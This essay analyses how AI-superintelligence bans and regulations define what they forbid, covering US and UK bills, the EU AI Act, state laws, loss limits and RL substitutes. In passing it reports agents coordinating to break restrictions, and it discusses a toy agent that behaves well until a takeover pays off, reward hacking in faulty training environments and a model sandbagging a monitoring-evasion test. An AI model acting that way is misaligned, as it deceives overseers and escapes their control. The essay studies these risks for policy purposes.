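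They acknowledge the ban's drawbacks. Society would give up the benefits of more capable AI, potentially for decades, although people could keep using existing applications. Research that moved AI towards ASI would stop, including work on algorithms that might also have improved useful products. Industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets might leak through inspections. They also see some risk that the ban would help authoritarian governments, though they consider this risk smaller than on the present course. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies this one.

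The new agreement would also change who updates the rules. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer countries have to consent. That should speed up changes both governments want. But if both had to agree, either could hold up a correction that would hurt its own laboratories.

### The American and British bills

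In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed bans that define the forbidden system by its capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American ban on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the forbidden system as AI that meets either of two criteria. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

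The bill's wording on modification would stop a company from avoiding the ban by skipping a final round of training, or by selling a model without the scaffold that makes it dangerous. Courts would still have to decide what "easily" means. Apart from the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

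Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's page *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. An earlier amendment that Sobel supported referred to AI that could escape human oversight and "upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Those terms are vaguer, and a court would find it harder to apply them than to decide whether a system could defeat the police.

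In addition to this general ban, the draft lists four precursor skills that officials could look for earlier: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Ministers could add to the list if Parliament agreed. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data and making sure that no "optimisation processes" reward them. That wording covers reinforcement learning and whatever might replace it. The draft would also ban automated AI research outright and require large suppliers of computing power to record their customers.

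The government does not support the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in a letter to back it, and its second reading was set for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Ministers were, however, considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

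### Knowing when a project has crossed the line

Nobody can say for certain what a model will be able to do before its training run ends. A developer might sincerely expect its next model to be useful and harmless. If the only offence were creating ASI, prosecutors could not bring a case until the ASI existed, and they might be unable to bring one by then.

The drafters respond by making earlier steps illegal as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training computation would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were already public in 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, respectively. With this approach, officials do not have to predict which project will produce ASI, but they also stop many projects that would not.

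ControlAI's draft uses a recklessness standard, making it a crime to ignore a substantial risk of developing ASI, or of helping others to develop it, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have held back. A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. If a company trained a model to write better software and found that it had also become better at breaking into computers without human direction, the presumption would apply even though the company never wanted that skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk properly or had gone ahead unreasonably. Because general-purpose models often improve at many tasks together, this rule could cover a large share of frontier development.

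Other critics might object that current systems already meet the definitions. The first part of the Sanders-Casar definition is the most open to this objection because it includes systems that only match people, which many would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill might permanently ban a product that was already available. Cappelletti's report describes the definition as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability, which would be a higher bar than the summary's "match or exceed", so the final wording will matter considerably.

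The sponsors might not mind if their ban covered current models. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Casar says that AI models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. The same release describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and says the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. The bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

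MIRI's first draft and the British bill largely avoid this objection by setting the threshold much higher, at the ability to destroy humanity or overpower the state. But that brings back Cohen's problem that nobody can safely test for such an ability, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the lower limits and lists.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The best precedent for this approach is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. It combines a general ban with lists of specific chemicals. It defines toxic chemicals by their effect on living things, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose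 criterion. It allows people to use chlorine to treat drinking water, for example, but not to gas people.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have little use except as weapons. The schedules do not determine what counts as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it to kill people still violates the Convention.

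The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists developed them in secret from the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, helped to expose it in 1992. The Convention's schedules still left them out when it came into force five years later. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after coming into contact with the poison. The agent was not on any schedule, but the general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon.

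The Chemical Weapons Convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had expanded the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and about 28 years after the Novichok programme became public. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed chemicals and was not itself on the list, but was still covered by the Convention's general ban.

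Drafters of an AI treaty can conclude from this that a general ban remains valid when its lists fall behind, but they should be less confident that it will prevent anything. The criterion made the Salisbury poison illegal, but nobody had to declare the chemical, so inspectors had not been looking for it, and the attackers used it anyway. MIRI's emergency procedure would update the lists much faster, provided that the agency learned of a new method in time.

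Chemistry is also easier to police in some respects. A laboratory can measure how toxic a substance is from a small sample, without endangering anyone outside. The Convention allows chemicals to be used for permitted purposes, so most of the chemical industry can continue, whereas the British draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence to deliberately developing ASI. After Salisbury, the British state could identify the poison, treat the survivors and press for a change to the schedules. If the drafters are right about ASI, a first violation might leave no government able to respond.

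## The case for leaving methods out of the law

The outcome-based treaty drafts still contain lists of methods and limits on computation, which an agency would have to keep revising. Other critics, many of them lawyers, would keep technical descriptions out of legislation as far as possible. They argue that engineers change how they build AI within months while a legislature may need years to amend a statute, so a definition can be wrong by the time anyone enforces it. They would rather attach legal duties to conduct, or to the companies that build AI, because both change more slowly. Most of these proposals are meant for safety duties and are harder to use for bans.

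### Rules about conduct

In *You Might Be a Robot*, the legal scholars Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They expect even careful definitions to soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. For instance, American vehicle safety standards are written on the assumption that only humans can drive, which could one day exclude self-driving systems that drive better than people. Insurance Journal (2019) describes a related example from their work. Some US laws identify the driver by where a person sits, so someone in the front seat of a self-driving truck might legally be driving it.

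Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". A law against secretly running hundreds of fake accounts would apply whether a person, a simple script or a language model ran them, and no court would have to decide what a bot is. Where a law must distinguish machines from people, they would let courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

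Khanna's proposed rule against a model changing its own shutdown controls already comes close to this advice. A ban on development is harder to write this way, because the statute still has to specify what nobody may develop or train. A rule about the machine's conduct avoids that difficulty, but nobody can break it until the machine exists and acts, which is too late if Cohen is right about agents that could take control. Deciding case by case is also a poor fit for a law with long prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A company planning a training run needs to know whether the run is legal before starting it.

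Osogami proposes a conduct rule that limits the length of an agent's autonomous action sequences, and a procedure for setting that limit. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators can treat sequences of T actions as low risk and permit them. More experience might then justify a further extension. Regulators would not need to know how the agent works, but they would be assuming that risk rises gradually with length. The toy calculation of an agent deciding whether to seize its reward channel shows how this could fail. If the permitted run sets the agent's horizon, the agent works honestly at limits up to 900 steps and attempts a takeover at 901, so its good record would have justified the extension that caused the harm.

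### Who should write the definition

Leaving definitions to regulators has become legally riskier in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) concludes that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies and have to get them right in the statute itself. That goes further than the ruling, in which the Court accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

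Under a second doctrine, courts want "clear congressional authorization" before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks defining frontier AI could be such a question. Congress could probably satisfy both doctrines by stating the danger in general terms and explicitly telling an agency to define the technical details and keep them current. If Congress left out the details and only hoped an agency would fill them in, a court might well reject the agency's definition.

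The institute's researchers would keep some technical criteria. Bullock and colleagues' *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) considers technical inputs, capability metrics, deployment context and epistemic elements (what somebody knows or expects about a model), as well as how to divide the work between a statute and the regulations made under it. Dividing the work lets an agency replace a number in a regulation without asking the legislature to reopen the statute. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI warns that quantitative thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete" but defends them because they keep a law narrow. A related LawAI article uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. An example would be a ban on transformers intended to stop dangerous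 agents.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and propose applying the law to large AI companies, whatever they build. The sample statutory language in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties can extend to all its risky activities, including how it guards algorithmic secrets, vets staff and uses models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict these duties should be, mentioning possibilities from public disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

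Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with medicine and finance. A drug takes years to develop and then stays the same, so regulators can approve the product. A bank changes its products continually, and a failure in its internal processes can create new dangers overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks in this respect.

Their main evidence against defining models comes from California's SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. This threshold seemed sensible while larger training runs were the main source of progress. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, such runs need scarce chips and energy that regulators can track, and researchers could roughly predict the capabilities a run would produce. But in September 2024, the month the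 bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Giving it more time to think improved its answers without further training. OpenAI also made a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell outside the bill. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

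A more elaborate definition of training computation might not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation used to produce synthetic training data or to run failed experiments. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all its running time might count as training. They also imagine a regulated model that discovers a better architecture, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the successor counts because a regulated model helped to create it, and whether the successor's successors count too. Legislators would not have to settle these questions if the law covered the company instead.

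The company-based approach also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers often make one by retraining, combining or scaffolding existing models, so a duty that begins with each new release can lead to disputes about what counts as a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems they are training, storing or deploying. They also object to laws that take effect only when a model shows a dangerous property, because a company that discovers the property becomes subject to the rules and so has a reason not to look for it.

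Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text still includes some technical description. To count research spending, it has to define research, and it refers to models "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". The word "particularly" makes these examples, so the clause would probably still apply if other methods replaced neural networks. A company might have a stronger case disputing the next requirement, that the model trains on "extensive, diverse datasets", because a system that learned almost entirely by acting in simulations might not meet it. They offer the wording only as an illustration, but any threshold based on spending has to define which spending counts.

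Their proposal also determines which companies a regulator supervises, but not what those companies are forbidden to build. A legislature that wanted a ban could forbid covered companies from doing any covered research, which would stop safety work as well. It could instead require them to get a regulator's permission for each major step. That would be more tolerable, but the regulator would need its own test for refusing permission, which would again require defining the danger.

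### The technique list in the EU's AI Act

The EU has tried both approaches to defining AI. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that covered software developed with any technique on an annexed list. The list had three parts: machine learning, including reinforcement learning and deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act, which means changing details of the law on its own unless the Parliament or the member states object.

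Large language models use deep learning, so they would have counted as AI systems under the 2021 text, and the arrival of ChatGPT did not make this list outdated. Separately, the draft lacked suitable duties for general-purpose models. The list itself covered too much. Any spreadsheet that fits a line through sales figures uses statistics, and any program that looks for a short delivery route uses search or optimisation. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version without the annex or the statistical category.

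The final Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI by function and requires no particular technique. It covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. But a formula that estimates the price of a house from its floor area also infers an output from an input, so the new wording could include much of the same ordinary software.

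In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines to narrow the definition. They exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple statistical prediction, and some systems that improve mathematical optimisation. A chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula and a forecast that only uses a historical average both fall outside the definition. The Commission conceded that some of the excluded optimisation systems can infer, but argued that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also explain inference by describing machine learning and logic-based approaches, much as the old annex did.

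The functional definition therefore reduced the EU's dependence on a list of techniques without ending it. Moving the detail into guidelines lets the Commission revise it without new legislation. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and they leave companies less certain about where the boundary lies. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a law that mostly imposes duties on particular uses of AI, but a company facing a criminal ban would reasonably want a clearer boundary.

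The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models also show that a law can set a numerical threshold and provide a way to correct it. Third Way, a US think tank, notes that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the vetoed SB 1047, requires only an annual reassessment. The critics' argument about slow legislatures is much weaker where an agency has this kind of power and uses it.

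### American definitions and their substitutes

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" by several kinds of criteria. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from data without human labels, as in pretraining), contain at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Under the order's main requirement, as LawAI describes it, companies that were developing such models or intended to had to report on their training, security measures and adversarial test results.

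The self-supervision criterion would have held up well so far. The word "generally" allowed for exceptions, and OpenAI built o1 by adding reinforcement learning to a model with ordinary pretraining, so o1 would still have met it. The parameter count was a weaker criterion because it excluded a model with eight billion parameters however dangerous the model was, and developers were learning to make small models more capable. The phrase "tens of billions" also left it unclear whether ten billion was enough. A model had to meet every criterion to be covered, so a developer could stay outside the definition by avoiding any one of them.

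Until the Commerce Department set more detailed conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so in practice the computing threshold mattered more than the elaborate definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation resulted from a change of government and came too early to show how well the order's wording would have lasted.

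An entry on the US export-control list depends much more directly on architecture. According to LawAI, it restricts software specially made to train a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to interpret geospatial images, such as those from drones, automatically. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image to detect patterns. The government added the entry in January 2020. Later that year, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Software that trained a vision transformer for the same task would fall outside the entry's wording. This gap opened within a year, though it may never have mattered because the entry covered so little software.

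New York's legislature tried to close such a gap before it caused trouble. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which would impose safety duties on the developers of frontier models. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also qualified if a developer made it by applying knowledge distillation to such a model at a computing cost above $5 million. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". One common method trains the student to minimise

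−Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token),

so that the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, and not just which token came next. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the original cost, which is why a limit on training computation would miss it.

The clause defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with similar capabilities. A developer could avoid this definition by training a student as large as its teacher, or by having the teacher score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, which is not supervised learning. The teacher also had to meet the main computation and cost test. A developer could therefore distil a large model into a medium one and the medium one into a small one, then argue that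 the small one was not covered because the medium one did not meet the test.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests a more general solution, counting teacher models as part of the student's development. If a teacher's training run took 2 × 10^26 operations, a student that needs only 10^24 of its own has a total of 2.01 × 10^26 and exceeds the limit. The paper also opposes leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations, because developers could use such omissions to hide much of their work. An accounting rule like this covers more substitutes than a clause about one technique. It could also classify a weekend project as a frontier model if the project learned from a large enough teacher, so the rule would need something like New York's $5 million minimum.

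Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. That law counts the computation in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but has no separate clause on distillation. If the New York text follows California's here too, cheap distilled models are outside the definition again. Both states have also moved partway towards regulating developers. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* notes that they use revenue as well as computing power to separate large developers from small ones.

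### Gene-edited crops

Crop regulation shows what can happen when a law defines what it covers by process and scientists then invent a new process. A 2001 EU directive regulates organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It exempts older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. From 2012, scientists developed CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. It can make a single small change and leave no foreign DNA in the plant, and the same change might have arisen by chance through irradiation.

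In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. The definition of genetic modification was broad enough to include gene editing, but lawmakers had written the exemption with older methods in mind. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the full authorisation for genetically modified organisms, while plants with many random mutations from radiation did not.

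The US Department of Agriculture reached the opposite result, though its rules also depended partly on process. They covered engineered plants if the developer had used material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium often used to carry genes into plant cells. Gene editing can avoid such material. In 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania State University scientist that a browning-resistant mushroom edited with CRISPR did not need its approval. In 2018 it announced that it would not regulate plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods, provided they were not pests themselves. It wrote broader exemptions into a new rule in 2020, but a federal court struck that rule down in December 2024 and the department went back to its older rules.

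Rules based on process can therefore cover too much or too little when the process changes. Like the EU directive, MIRI's clause on all "paradigms beyond machine learning" would automatically include new methods, even harmless ones. A ban on "transformers trained by reinforcement learning" would miss a new method, as the American rule does. Someone who fears extinction from AI would presumably prefer the European mistake, but that mistake has burdened European plant breeders, and the EU has been slow to correct it.

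The Commission proposed a new regulation in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Gene-edited plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be largely exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms. Other edited plants, and any edited to tolerate herbicides, would remain under those rules. The new regulation applies only two years after it enters into force, so the 2018 ruling still determines how the EU treats these crops in late 2026. The delay of at least nine years between the ruling and the new rules taking effect is the best evidence for the critics' claim about slow legislatures, though crops are an unusually divisive subject in Europe. The new regulation also still depends on method, because it lists the editing techniques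 that qualify for lighter treatment, so a future technique might need another amendment.

### Small newcomers and cheap models

A rule based on research spending can also become outdated. Suppose the cost of developing a particular dangerous capability falls threefold a year, the same rate as in the earlier illustration of algorithmic progress. A capability that cost $1 billion to develop at the start would cost about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. A newcomer could then develop it while spending far less than the threshold. The rule would still cover the original companies at the frontier, but it would miss a growing number of dangerous projects behind them.

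Newcomers can also move quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1. An organisation that steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, may need almost no research budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They think society might then need strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, but these would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, but say they otherwise have no very good answer. They worry less about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, because courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so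 few firms at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice.

A mixed rule might catch more newcomers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that has spent a certain amount or trained a model above a computation limit. They acknowledge that this brings back some of the problems of defining a model by its training. A law could also cover people who alter a model that somebody else trained. According to MultiState, Colorado's AI law and similar bills extend developers' duties to those who intentionally and substantially modify a system. Courts would have to decide which changes are substantial.

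Missing a newcomer is a much smaller problem for a disclosure law than for a ban. A regulator that fails to get a safety report from one small company still learns a great deal from the others. But if a ban on superintelligence doesn't cover the company that builds it, the ban may achieve nothing, even if every other company complies.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Such limits would apply to a method's result, so they would not need to describe the method. An important advantage of limiting loss rather than computation is that it accounts for better algorithms. If a laboratory finds an algorithm that gets twice as much from the same chips, the amount of computation stays the same but the loss falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of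 Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who for this reason considers loss "directionally much better than just compute". Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with using loss as a measure, all of which Pachocki conceded. Laboratories' loss figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it does not capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the figures comparable fairly easily by testing every company's models on a shared dataset. They are less troubled by the uncertain link between loss and danger because they think development should slow down now anyway.

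Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. His most concrete objection is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while permitting the more capable o3.

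He also thinks that laboratories could easily evade the limit by changing the training procedure to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. For example, a company might measure its model early and then train it on more text in a later stage that it calls post-training. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and possibly train the model briefly themselves to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. That could work, but the auditors would again need to know a lot about methods, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

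Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts. A badly designed environment can reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is first-hand evidence that the method can cause harm, but it does not show how far such a limit would shift the laboratories' work.

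The limit could also make a later acceleration worse. Laboratories might use the time to find better ways to train models, as Lorica notes in his summary of Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of algorithms that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump back towards their earlier trend. Someone might also steal the algorithms before then. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms too. That restriction would have to specify which research counts, which would bring methods back into the rules.

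Even an honest laboratory could build a system that loss per token does not measure well. The measure suits a model that assigns a probability to each next token. A model that refines a whole passage at once may give only an estimate of that probability or a bound on it, and a system built from logical rules may not have a pretraining loss at all. Regulators could still test such systems on solving problems, writing software or operating a computer, and compare the results with those of a language model.

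Kaplan's counter-proposal relies partly on measures of that kind. According to 凤凰网科技, he would keep tracking loss but also measure the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after a new model finishes training. The additional measures depend much less on how a laboratory built its system, and the capability score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But the capability tests still come after training, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to evade monitoring. Outsiders would also find it difficult to estimate the speed-up in research, because most of the evidence is the company's own records of how its staff and models spend their time.

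## Would a ban on reinforcement learning catch its substitutes?

A legislature that banned a training method would likely choose reinforcement learning (RL). RL agents are the central example in Cohen and colleagues' proposal to forbid long-term planning agents, and Kaplan considers RL riskier than pretraining. How well such a ban would work depends on what developers could use instead and how much capability they would lose by switching. Researchers have published several substitutes, and since 2025 they have compared three of them directly with RL on language models: distillation, evolution strategies and prompt evolution.

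### What reinforcement learning calculates

For a given question, a language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π(y) to each possible answer y. RL adds a reward R(y), which might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where E means the average over answers that the model itself produces. The reward often comes from a separate program, such as one that checks a sum, and the developer cannot calculate directly how the program's verdict would change with each parameter. RL gets round this with the policy gradient:

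∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)].

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y) makes answer y more likely, so the developer only has to sample answers, score them, and make each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

Most of the experiments below use a version of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, gave it no worked examples, and raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from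 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

Schuett's example definition of RL names a value function, which is already a weakness. Many earlier systems trained a second network to estimate value, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

### Training a model on its own successes

The closest substitute for RL looks like ordinary supervised learning. A developer has the model attempt many problems, discards the failures, and trains it to imitate the successes with the same next-token procedure as in pretraining. Engineers often call this rejection sampling. The reward is used only to filter the attempts, so the training code doesn't need to include one.

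A small example shows how close the two methods are. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.2, and a single parameter θ sets that probability through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of log p with respect to θ is then 1 − p, or 0.8. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, only right answers contribute to the policy gradient, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

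If the developer instead fine-tunes on the accepted answers, each one contributes 0.8 to the gradient. The filter accepts 20 out of 100 attempts, so the total is 16, or 0.16 per attempt. If the developer averages over the accepted answers alone, the gradient is 0.8, and a step one-fifth as large produces the same change in the model.

This also holds for models with many more parameters. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient from fine-tuning on successes equals the policy gradient divided by the success rate (in the one-parameter example, 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8). The developer must collect new attempts before every step for the two to match. A developer who does so could train the same model under a law that banned policy gradients but allowed fine-tuning on successes, just by writing the code differently.

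Developers often break that condition, because generating and checking new answers can cost far more than further training on answers they already have. Suppose the model trains on its 20 old successes until p reaches 0.5. Those successes now contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 per original attempt, whereas RL with new attempts would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a larger model, the two updates can also point in different directions. Russo describes a case in which one round of filtering barely helps. A system chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If it imitates its successes perfectly, its success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the available improvement. Further rounds would raise the rate slowly.

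The mix of questions also matters. Suppose a hard question has p = 0.2 and an easy one has p = 0.8, each with its own parameter. The policy gradient is 0.16 for both. If the developer averages the successes separately for each question, fine-tuning gives 0.8 for the hard question and 0.2 for the easy one, so it changes the hard question's parameter four times as much. Pooling all the successes instead makes the two changes equal again. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that averaging by question can alter the direction of an update as well as its size.

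Filtering also differs from RL when rewards are graded, because RL can give a half-right answer half the credit, while a filter can only accept or reject it. Russo shows that a developer could imitate partial credit by keeping each answer with a probability equal to its score, so that an answer scoring 0.7 is kept 70 per cent of the time. A fixed pass mark imitates RL less closely, and one set too high favours choices that usually go badly but occasionally go very well. Filtering also discards failed answers, which GRPO uses to make bad answers less likely. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO reduces to weighted supervised learning on good and bad answers. A developer could therefore include failed answers with negative weights and still describe the work as supervised learning.

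Neither method can learn from a success that never happens, because both gradients are zero when p is zero. RL developers can add a bonus for unusual attempts, but Russo warns that repeated filtering has no forced exploration and could stall. A developer could partly compensate by collecting more varied attempts from the model.

These differences would make filtering slower or less reliable than RL in some cases, but laboratories already use both. When training R1, DeepSeek ran RL, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then RL again. A ban on RL would prohibit both RL stages but still allow the rejection sampling and fine-tuning, which could partly replace them.

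### Learning from recorded behaviour

A developer can also train a system on records of what other systems or people did, labelled with the results. The best-known early example, the Decision Transformer of 2021, learned to predict the next action in a record from the situation and the score that the record eventually achieved. When an operator asked for a high score, the model produced actions typical of high-scoring records. It could learn without trying any actions itself, so a definition of RL that requires trial and error would probably not cover it. A company might even train such a model on logs that its own RL agents produced before the ban.

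This method has the known weakness that it can fail to distinguish luck from skill. If a trader once made a fortune on a reckless bet, the record of that bet has a high score, and a model asked for high scores may learn to bet recklessly. Russo points out that this is less of a problem when a model writes text, because nothing random happens between tokens. Agents that deal with markets or other people do face chance events, so this substitute is weaker for some of the agents that worry legislators most.

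### Copying a model that RL has trained

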